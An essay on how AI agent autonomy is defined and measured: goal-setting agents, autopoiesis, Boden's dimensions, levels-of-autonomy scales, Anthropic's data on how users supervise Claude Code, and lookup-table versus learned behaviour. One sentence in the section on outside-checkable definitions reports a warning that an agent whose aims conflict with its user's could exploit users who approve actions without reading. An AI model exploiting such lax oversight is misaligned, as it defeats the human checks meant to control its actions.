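The second step matters because, at any given moment, an agent would learn little from practising most goals. Imagine a robot that pushes a block successfully 98% of the time, stacks two blocks on 40% of attempts, up from 20% yesterday, and has never stacked ten. It would learn most by practising with two. Once it can stack two reliably, three may become the best choice. Sigaud and colleagues describe children organizing their own learning in much the same way, avoiding goals that are too easy or too hard.

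Many robots that follow spoken or written instructions use the same methods as autotelic agents, which set their own goals. Sigaud and colleagues do not count these robots as autotelic, because a person chooses their goals.

An agent called IMAGINE can expand its own goal space. It explores a simulated playground while a simulated tutor describes, in simple language, the interesting things it does. These descriptions become goals, and IMAGINE can recombine their parts into new ones. For instance, after hearing about lifting a cup and pushing a ball, such an agent could set itself the goal of lifting a ball. Two related agents, DECSTR and GANGSTR, represent goals as spatial relations between objects. A tutor helps GANGSTR learn through a procedure called "Help Me Explore".

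Sigaud and colleagues include tutors because an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and might even be dangerous. They want people to be able to influence which goals an agent can represent and which it tends to choose, much as a teacher does with a child. In 2021 this was mostly a plan. They judged that none of the three agents could recognize when someone was trying to teach it, or learn just by watching someone else.

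These agents have considerably more control over their goals than the hospital robot does, but their designers still build in the form that goals take, the rule for choosing among them and the reward for success. Sigaud and colleagues make a similar criticism of other research on open-ended learning. They ask where all the tasks and rewards are supposed to come from, and say that in practice researchers define a limited space of rewards and draw from it. IMAGINE goes beyond a fixed list of goals by building on its tutor's language, but its designers decided that it would pursue the things the tutor describes. Their design is still more general than an instruction to fetch blood samples, and it leaves much more for the agent to learn from experience.

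*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) distinguishes weak from strong autonomy. Agents with weak autonomy choose their own means to goals that others define, and Yamada places many current AI systems in this class. Agents with strong autonomy set and revise their own goals and values. To make this possible, Yamada proposes a "self modification function" that can rebuild the part of the agent that evaluates actions, as well as its perception, memory and movement. The paper presents a design but no implementation or experiments, so it does not show that such an agent would work.

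Yamada is also sympathetic to the idea that intelligence could develop from maximizing value alone, without goals from outside, if the value function were well designed. But whoever designed that function would be supplying the standard by which the agent judges every goal it sets or abandons.

### Systems that produce themselves

A tradition in theoretical biology avoids installed motives by tying autonomy to what keeps a living thing in existence. It began in the 1970s with Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the organization of living systems. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together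 for the reactions to continue.

In 1979 Varela extended the idea beyond chemistry, defining an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another for their existence and together make up a recognizable unit. The processes need not physically make or destroy anything, so a system could be autonomous without being alive.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in a review also titled *Autonomy*, call this constitutive autonomy. They contrast it with behavioural autonomy, which covers most uses of the word in robotics and AI, including acting without human help, pursuing goals and coping flexibly with change. The constitutive view is more precise. Behavioural definitions are often so loose that almost anything qualifies. Froese and colleagues cite Stan Franklin, who defines an autonomous agent as a creature that acts to further its own agenda, and then gives a thermostat as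 an example of something with an overriding concern about what to do next. Under Varela's definition, a system is autonomous if its own activity produces and maintains it.

The hospital robot fails because a factory made its wheels and circuits, and driving around the wards does nothing to renew them. It would still be a robot after a month in a cupboard, whereas a cell that stops all its chemistry eventually falls apart. Learning, motivations and self-set goals would not change this. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Uribe drew the same conclusion about machines in general. Froese and colleagues accept that the view excludes all the robots of their time and most, if not all, artificial agents.

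This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to compare machines, so some researchers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Mark Bickhard, for instance, calls a system autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. A robot that finds its own charger would then be slightly autonomous, and one that also replaced its worn parts would be more so. Varela, by contrast, held that a system is either autopoietic or not, with no stages in between.

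The definition does not rule out artificial life. Varela thought people could in principle make autopoietic systems at will. Researchers have simulated them on computers since 1974 and have worked on chemical versions in the laboratory since the early 1990s. They disagree about whether a simulation can itself be autopoietic. In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo write that systems with constitutive autonomy have so far been elusive.

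If a chemist made an artificial cell, its starting ingredients would reflect the chemist's knowledge, but the chemist would not have to install a goal of staying alive. Some of the cell's reactions would keep it going and others would destroy it, whatever anyone intended. This is the best available answer to the worry about installed motives, because the standard of success comes from the system's own existence.

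Varela's definition concerns goals rather than knowledge. A bacterium is autonomous in his sense because it maintains itself, but it inherits most of its responses. On the experience-based definition, it may have little more autonomy than Russell and Norvig's dung beetle. The hospital robot plays no part in its own construction, but it could use years of experience to choose every route. It would then be autonomous on the experience-based definition but not on Varela's.

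### Boden's three dimensions

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1993) argues that autonomy is "not an all-or-nothing property". She starts from two conflicting intuitions. People feel less autonomous if their surroundings determine what they do, as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner suggested when he credited the environment with human achievements. But many robot builders of the early 1990s thought that a machine following an internal plan was a mere puppet, and preferred robots whose bodies and circuits let them respond directly to the world.

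To reconcile these, Boden distinguishes three aspects of how an agent controls its behaviour. The first is how far its responses depend on inner mechanisms shaped by its past, and not just on the present situation. The second is how far it generated those mechanisms itself. The third is whether it can reflect on them or selectively change them. Boden did not score particular machines, but the dimensions are easy to apply roughly:

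| | Past experience shapes its responses | It generated its own control mechanisms | It can reflect on or change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot that takes any order | Little | No | No |
| Hospital robot with built-in motivations | Some, through its battery level | No | No |
| IMAGINE | Much | Partly, by composing new goals | Little |
| Bacterium | A little | Largely, from inherited genes | No |
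| Adult human | Much | Partly | Yes |

The second dimension concerns the designer's influence most directly. Boden's example is a computer model of flocking by Craig Reynolds. Each simulated bird, or "Boid", keeps its distance from other objects, matches the speed and direction of its neighbours, and moves towards the centre of the nearby group. When the flock meets an obstacle, it splits, flows around it and joins up again. Reynolds wrote these three rules for each Boid, but no rule for the flock as a whole. Built-in rules can therefore produce behaviour that nobody specified, which Boden counts as a kind of self-generation.

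The example is less convincing as an account of goals. No Boid has the goal of keeping the flock together, and a result doesn't become the program's own just because it surprises the programmer. Boden's third dimension comes closer to what people usually mean by having goals of one's own. A person inherits hunger but can decide to fast for a political cause. The insect-like robots that Boden admired for their self-organization had no comparable ability. Boden looked instead to older AI programs, which planned at several levels, for models of deliberate self-control.

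Even someone who fasts judges hunger against a wider concern that also came from somewhere, perhaps from parents, teachers or friends. Requiring an agent to have chosen all its motives would therefore rule out people as well as robots. Boden allows for motives from outside and looks at what the agent can do with them. A robot that can only rank its built-in motives by strength has less autonomy than one that can revise them based on experience.

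Froese and colleagues adopt Boden's idea and treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions of one continuum, but they acknowledge that nobody has precise criteria for measuring the degrees. Boden also gives no weights for combining the three dimensions. IMAGINE ranks above a bacterium on the first dimension and below it on the second, so the scheme does not determine which is more autonomous overall.

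## Autonomy as acting without human involvement

Placing an agent on Boden's dimensions requires knowing how it acquired its motives and control mechanisms. Engineers and policymakers usually ask the simpler question of how much a system does before a person has to step in. This is operational autonomy, and researchers have been developing scales for it since the 1970s.

### Levels of automation

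The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. No robot could yet do one-off underwater jobs by itself, so the computer took over parts of the work. With one system of the period, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut by gripping, turning and pulling until it came free. The arm then worked alone, but the operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

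Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. In the version people usually quote today, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

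Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later applied such levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital monitor might collect and analyse a patient's readings by itself but leave the treatment to a doctor. The car industry has its own scale for driving automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as proof that regulation can be based on such levels.

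Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that Sheridan's levels take the machine's abilities for granted. The levels specify who starts an action, who ends it and who may intervene. Some newer scales mix the two. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, set out four scales for AI agents, by Morris and colleagues, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by the intergovernmental organisation OECD, and by Feng, McDonald and Zhang:

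| Scale | Lowest level | In between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | AI is a tool for minor subtasks | AI is a consultant, a collaborator or an expert | AI is fully autonomous |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | AI does one task alone | AI does more and more tasks alone, with a person available | AI does all tasks without oversight |
| OECD | AI only recommends | AI acts if a person approves, or unless a person stops it | AI acts without human involvement |
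| Feng and colleagues | User operates the agent | User collaborates, advises or approves | User only observes |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends partly on ability, because agents that handle more tasks rank higher. Feng and colleagues try to leave ability out of theirs.

### One request at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can keep an agent's model, tools and environment the same and still choose how often it must involve its user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every step, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is narrow.

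They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency. If it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its sums, it is still highly autonomous.

To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. What happens next depends on the user's role:

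1. An operator plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, and offers code completions while the user analyses data. It does nothing until the user asks for it or approves it.
2. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and divides up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data. When the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.
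3. A consultant leaves most of the planning and work to the agent, which asks which topics to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. An approver specifies in advance which actions need permission. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off.
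5. An observer sends the request and receives a finished report with code and figures. The user can read a log of what the agent is doing, but the only control is an emergency off switch.

Agents at both level 3 and level 4 contact the user. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report before writing it, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a format, a casual document with bullet points, and asks the user only to approve or reject it.

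Feng and colleagues do not treat the higher levels as better. Users who want to practise a skill may prefer level 1 or 2, while level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see a possible use for it in closed simulations, or where the material is so complex that people would introduce errors.

The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a chatbot directs a medical agent's every step, the medical agent is at level 1 even when no person is watching either of them. A low level therefore guarantees human involvement only if the user is human.

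The separation from capability also weakens in the test that Feng and colleagues propose. They would run an agent on a set of tasks without help and place it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen threshold on all the main ones. Otherwise, a stand-in user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. Suppose the threshold is 80%. An agent that scores 70% alone, 74% with approvals and 83% with advice is at level 3. If its developer swaps in a better model that scores 85% alone, the agent moves to level 5, even if nobody has changed when it is supposed to consult its user. Easier tasks could also raise its level.

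Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. The TrustX framework uses these levels to help sort a company's agents by risk, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses them to decide where a workflow needs checkpoints. The paper treats reversibility separately because it depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, an email to a thousand customers is equally hard to take back whether or not a manager approved it.

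### Learning as a separate dimension

Lassiter and Bent describe agents along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They define autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. Unlike Russell and Norvig, they treat learning as separate from autonomy, so an agent can have one without the other.

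The split is clearer in the definitions than in the measurements. Under learning and adaptation, the survey lists how much computing each completed task takes, the share of an agent's actions that are valid, how often it gets stuck repeating itself, and how much its results vary between runs. A locked system, whose behaviour rule does not change after release, could do well on all of these. But one scale in the same part of the survey requires an agent to notice that its approach has failed and try another.

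The measure closest to learning, the "adaptability delta", appears under goal-directed behaviour instead. It is an agent's performance after seeing a few examples minus its performance with none. An agent that solves 60% of tasks without examples and 75% with them has a delta of 15 points. The tester supplies the examples, so a high delta does not show that the agent can learn from its own actions.

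### How much autonomy users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people supervise agents in everyday use. The researchers could follow whole sessions of Claude Code. They also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from the public interface customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models, but they could not link those calls into sessions. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the data directly, so Claude classified it.

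Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users may have contributed to the fall, along with people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

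Turn length increased smoothly across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release, so the trend gives some support to treating autonomy and capability separately. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work with the same freedom in a shorter turn.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action in advance, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

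That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. At the time, Claude Code asked new users to approve every action unless they changed the settings, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months may have been more eager to delegate from the start.

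The agent's own behaviour also affected how long it ran. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic does not claim that Claude Code always stopped at the right moments.

Of the tool calls from customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

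These percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real attacks. The sample covers only Anthropic's models and gives extra weight to long jobs with many calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find.

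Greater operational autonomy in Claude Code was associated with the users' experience, not the agent's. Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions a person had completed, and a new user and an experienced one could give the same model different amounts of freedom on the same day. Notes saved from earlier sessions might have made the agent more useful to the experienced user, but a count of sessions cannot show whether they did.

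A follow-up in June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined what users knew about their tasks in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, while a prompt from an expert led to about twelve. Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may give an agent more to do. But the gap between novices and experts remained when the researchers compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar economic value.

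*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements when an agent's record shows it to be reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This is a more deliberate version of what Claude Code's users seem to do. An agent could earn autonomy this way without learning anything. It might follow the same rules on its hundredth task as on its first, but by then its supervisors would have 99 results to judge it by.

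### A definition that outsiders can check

The best argument for the operational definition is that people can observe and regulate this kind of autonomy without knowing where an agent's behaviour came from. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent asks permission before deleting a file can tell it to delete one and see whether it asks. The inspector would need the agent's training history, its stored notes and a way to separate their effects to find out how far the agent's own experience produced that behaviour. Legal definitions of AI also often refer to independence from people.

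Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make a similar argument from their work at ExxonMobil. AI changes too quickly for a company to rewrite its rules for every new model design, so they want levels of autonomy to depend on what outsiders can observe and on who has the authority to decide. Lawyers and risk managers also have to apply the levels, so the levels cannot require an AI researcher's knowledge.

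Their scheme scores capability and permission separately, each from 1 to 5. Capability sets an upper limit on permission, but an agent may be allowed much less than it can do, like an employee who could sign a contract but needs a manager's approval. The permission level depends on risk, including whether someone can undo the agent's actions. A coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system can work with light supervision because a programmer can restore the old version, but commands to a chemical plant are harder to undo. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at levels 1 to 3, where people do the work or supervise it.

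Operational autonomy is easier to observe than the influence of experience, but it can still be difficult to observe. Anthropic had almost a million tool calls and could not determine exactly how many involved a person. Even when an agent requires approval, the user may click "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem at level 4, and add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit it. They also warn against assuming that a lower level is much safer. A level 4 agent that can make money as soon as its user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that makes money alone.

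### The toaster and the thermostat

This definition counts fully scripted machines as highly autonomous, including an Argo float and Russell and Norvig's pre-set clock. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a toaster that runs for the same length of time whatever bread is in it. Many researchers would object that this is automation, and would reserve "autonomy" for a machine that responds to its surroundings, such as a toaster that senses when the bread is done.

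Feng and colleagues can accept the result. Their calculator agent has high autonomy and can do almost nothing, which they don't see as a contradiction because they don't define autonomy as a measure of intelligence. This is reasonable for someone responsible for safety, because a scripted pump running all night with nobody watching matters whether or not the pump is intelligent.

Goodrich and colleagues offer a more informative reply, which measures how well a machine manages without help. They define its behaviour potential, BP, as the set of all the courses of events it could produce within a time limit, from any starting point. Its success potential, SP, is the part of that set in which it reaches its goal. They call the ratio of their sizes fulfilment:

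Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Suppose the toaster's owner buys ten kinds of bread, and the fixed time is right for six. If each kind counts as one course of events, the toaster's fulfilment is 0.6. It runs without help, but someone needs to watch it when it toasts the other four kinds. A toaster with a sensor that handled all ten would score 1. The measure therefore distinguishes a machine that can be left unsupervised from one that only runs without help.

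A simple thermostat can also score 1. Goodrich and colleagues imagine one that controls an air conditioner and must cool a room to a set temperature. It always succeeds if it has enough time and a powerful enough air conditioner. They conclude that it is autonomous in the sense of needing no human input, but not in the sense of being able to do many interesting things, because its behaviour potential is small.

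Fulfilment and behaviour potential do not depend on how a machine acquired its behaviour. A toaster that had finished learning when to stop would score the same as one built with that rule.

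## Whether built-in and learned can be told apart

Whether a toaster learned when to stop or was built with the rule matters for experience-based autonomy, but not for fulfilment. No one can tell which from its behaviour, because any learner could have a double that behaves identically but only looks up its answers.

### Two levers and fifteen rows

Russell and Norvig pointed out in 1995 that a table can describe any agent. They also wrote that an agent running on such a table has "no autonomy at all", because its best actions are all built in. These claims are hard to reconcile. A table can also describe an agent that learns, and someone could build a machine that runs on that table and acts the same way.

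Suppose an agent gets four pulls in total on two levers, and each pull either wins or loses. Its program keeps a score for each lever, adding one for a win and subtracting one for a loss. The agent pulls the lever with the higher score, or the left one if the scores are tied. This is a very simple form of reinforcement learning.

The agent sees at most three outcomes before its last choice, so it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories. Its own pulls need no separate entry, because the outcomes determine them. Here is everything it can do:

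| Outcomes so far | It pulls left after | It pulls right after |
|---|---|---|
| None | The start | – |
| One | Win | Loss |
| Two | Win, win; win, loss; loss, loss | Loss, win |
| Three | Win, win, win; win, win, loss; win, loss, win; loss, loss, win | Win, loss, loss; loss, win, win; loss, win, loss; loss, loss, loss |

A second agent keeps no scores. Its program consists only of these 15 rows, and before each pull it looks up the row that matches the outcomes so far. If the left-hand lever pays on 20% of pulls and the right-hand one on 80%, both agents have a 90% chance of choosing the right-hand lever on their last pull. If the odds are reversed, both have the same chance of choosing the left-hand one. Their agent programs differ, but because they have the same agent function, no experiment with the levers could tell them apart. It is therefore impossible to tell from the agent function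 alone whether an agent's behaviour is learned.

Whatever happens to the levers during the four pulls, the table agent copes exactly as well as the agent that keeps scores. This contradicts Russell and Norvig's explanation, which is that a table-driven agent would be lost if its environment changed unexpectedly. The table agent is lost only at the fifth pull, for which it has no row. A longer table would help, but each further pull roughly doubles its length, and an agent with 100 pulls would need about 10³⁰ rows. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The size of the tables is a good reason not to build such agents, but it has nothing to do with autonomy.

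### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to make an argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then repeats the search with the conversation so far. There would be roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, but Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

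The machine could respond sensibly in any hour-long conversation, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Russell and Norvig make the same complaint about the pre-set clock. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it came about as well as on what the machine would do in every possible situation.

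In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) replies that nobody needs to have thought of the table's responses. If researchers had a working program that modelled a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, much as software already rewrites programs to run faster. Anyone who credited the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

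Someone could produce the lever table the same way, by running the score-keeping program on all 15 histories and saving the results, without deciding any of the rows. A table's contents can also come from other sources. The textbook chapter *Agents That Plan* lists designers, learning and evolution as possible sources of the actions in a simple reactive agent. Russell and Norvig mention a table-driven agent that learns its own entries, and object only that this would take forever.

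McDermott's reply works well for the lever example, where the conversion doesn't change the first four pulls. It is less decisive against Block, who also thinks that looking up a reply is too simple a process to count as thought, however the table was produced.

### What the program contained beforehand

A more promising test for separating the learned from the built-in is how much information about this particular environment the program contained before its first percept. The mechanism in the pre-set clock contained the date of the customer's trip. A designer who had never seen the levers could have written the 15 rows, and would have written the same ones whichever lever was better, so the rows contain no information about which to choose. Only the outcomes can lead the agent to the better lever, so its final choice depends heavily on its experience. On this view, the 1995 verdict on table-driven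 agents was too sweeping.

Even Block's machine gets some of its information from experience. Suppose a visitor gives the name Ann, and the machine uses it half an hour later. The programmers wrote replies for every name, so the machine uses Ann only because the visitor typed it. The machine's puns still come from the programmers. One table can therefore produce behaviour that is partly learned and partly built in.

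Reading the program is not always enough to apply this test. Two designers might each write a program with the single instruction "always pull left", one after watching the left lever pay out all morning and the other after tossing a coin. The first program contains knowledge about the levers and the second contains a guess, although the code is identical. Telling them apart requires knowing how each designer came to write the instruction.

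The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the environment. The 15 rows have no built-in assumption about which lever is better, but they do have a built-in assumption that a lever that has won will probably win again. In a room where the winning lever alternates, starting with the right, the agent pulls left, right, left and right, and loses all four times. A designer who knew about the alternation would have written a different table.

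Every learner has assumptions of this kind. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, cites a theorem that no learning method is completely general, because each one does badly on some pattern of data. So calling an agent's behaviour "learned" is not very informative unless we also say what it learned. The lever agent learned which lever to pull, but its designer built in the assumption that levers are steady.

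### The designer's rule, reward and data

Block argued that people who build general principles of learning into a machine do not thereby own the results, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if it owes a great deal to skilful parents. Block was answering the objection that the argument about the conversation machine would give programmers the credit for any intelligent machine. This is a version of the worry that everything an agent learns is the designer's work if the designer also supplies the learning rule.

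When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain cells in their brains start to map the surroundings. Zador explains that the tendency to form maps is innate, but a rat has to learn each map, and it makes a new one in every new place. Similarly, the lever agent repeats winning actions because its designer built it to, but it now pulls right instead of left because of the outcomes it has experienced.

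Rewards are harder to attribute to experience, since the lever agent's designer decided that wins are worth having. In open-ended work, it may not even be clear what counts as a win. An agent in an office's computer system can see what its actions change, but as *Echo* (2026) explains, nothing there automatically shows whether a change was what the task required.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, hope to base rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of an expert's opinion of an action before its effects are known. In one of their examples, a user asks to get fitter, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. That reward then changes according to how satisfied the user later is. People would still decide what the agent is rewarded for, even though the amount of reward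 would depend on the agent's experience.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains an agent without an external reward for part of the training. The agent tries its own actions and learns from the results, but its designers decided that it should learn from them.

Whoever controls an agent's experience can use it to build something in. To make the lever agent prefer the right lever, a designer could rig the first two pulls so that left loses and right wins. The agent would then pull right twice more, whatever happened on the third pull. It would have learned this from its own percepts, but the designer would have decided what it learned. Developers of language models have similar control when they select the training text.

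### Whose knowledge a pretrained model has

The second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* divides the computation behind an agent's behaviour by who does it and when. The designer does the design-time computation. The agent does offline computation, which can include learning, before it has to act, and online computation between observing the world and acting. *Designing Agents* (2023), a section of the third edition, gives the example of a medical system, for which working out how diseases relate to symptoms is offline and dealing with a particular patient is online.

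For a language model, the network's structure and training rule are chosen at design time, and pretraining happens offline. This distinction separates a trained model from hand-written rules, but it does not identify whose experience the model learned from. Poole and Mackworth put learning from an agent's own past experiences and learning from "data it has been given" in the same offline category.

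The result can reasonably be called built-in knowledge, because a new coding agent knows Python before its first customer types anything. Its weights also contain a huge amount of information about the world. If Australia's capital were Sydney, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. But it would be odd to call this the designer's knowledge. The clockmaker knew all about the trip to Australia, whereas nobody on the K2 Team could know more than a tiny fraction of what was in the text they chose for training their models.

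Knowledge gained in training arguably counts as experience if the agent is the network rather than the finished product. The agent's first percept then came at the start of training, long before the product was released. A person who learned Australia's capital from a book has still learned it, and the network also got it from text.

Silver and Sutton would reject this. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and contrast it with "human data", such as human-written text. A model in pretraining gets no data on what its own actions would do. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*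 (2026) similarly contrasts learning once from a fixed dataset with continually gathering new data through interaction.

By Silver and Sutton's definition, some training before release counts as experience. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, was first trained on about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. All of that learning is already in the program when a mathematician first uses it. The same knowledge can therefore be learned from experience for the program in training and built in for the copy that the mathematician uses.

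Silver and Sutton's distinction between human data and experience isn't absolute either. They note in a footnote that the two are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that pretraining does not belong to any individual agent. They hold that an autonomous agent's behaviour must relate back to what that particular agent has experienced and learned. A company can start a thousand copies of one model, all with the same training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore regard current language-model agents as types, not individuals. They add that people still prescribe what these agents learn and how.

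They see more promise in a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues. Each character in a simulated village began with a one-paragraph description and then built up its own memories. But the characters sometimes embellished what they knew with facts from the underlying model's pretraining, and their answers alone would not have shown what came from pretraining and what came from experience.

Pretraining may have more in common with evolution than with either a designer's knowledge or an individual's experience. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. These animals have had almost no time to learn, so most of what they need must be in their innate wiring, which evolution produced by favouring animals whose brains worked. An artificial network usually starts without such an inheritance, so its training has to provide what animals get from both evolution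 and individual learning. Zador suggests that "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

The comparison suits pretraining because evolution also acts before an individual's life begins, without anyone having to understand the result. But the two differ in how much each individual inherits. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify each one. Zador compares this to a lookup table. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Specifying where a connection goes takes about 37 bits, so the whole brain would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome can hold about one gigabyte, roughly half a million times too little, so it can specify only general rules for wiring the brain.

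A new copy of a language model inherits everything the original learned, because it gets every weight. It comes with facts such as the street names of Paris, whereas a newborn rat inherits only the ability to make maps. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a complex circuit could arise from a much simpler genome. A network that developed this way would resemble a newborn animal more closely than a copied language model does.

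Much of this disagreement is about what to count as the agent. Pretraining is experience, though passive, if the agent is the network from its first day of training, but it is built-in knowledge if the agent is the copy a customer uses. That copy inherits far more detailed knowledge than any animal does. The second definition seems more useful for judging autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, since they wanted to know whether an agent can cope when its built-in assumptions fail, and a deployed agent's assumptions include whatever it absorbed in pretraining.

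### Learning after release

If the agent is the deployed copy, what happens after release matters most for its autonomy. The stages compare as follows:

| Stage | Kind of computation | Does the agent generate the data by acting? | Is the result there before the first task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the network and training rule | Design-time | No | Yes |
| Pretraining | Offline | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Offline | Yes | Yes |
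| Learning within a conversation | Online | Partly | No |
| Saving notes from its own tasks | Online | Yes | No |
| Updating the weights after release | Offline or online | Depends on whose tasks supply the data | No |

A language model with fixed weights is like a much larger version of the lever table, since its weights determine how likely each next token is after any given input. Anyone who denies that the table's 15 rows can learn should therefore also deny that a language model can learn during a conversation. But weights that stopped changing months ago cannot contain information about which of two new levers pays. If the model settles on the better lever after a few pulls, it has learned which one is better from the conversation. Silver and Sutton agree that an agent can adapt to experience either in context or by changing its weights.

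Built-in and learned knowledge are harder to tell apart when the model may already be able to answer correctly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine teaching multiplication to a model with no prior exposure to it, by telling the model to add A to itself B times. Real models' pretraining data includes a lot of multiplication, so a correct answer could come from the explanation or from the weights.

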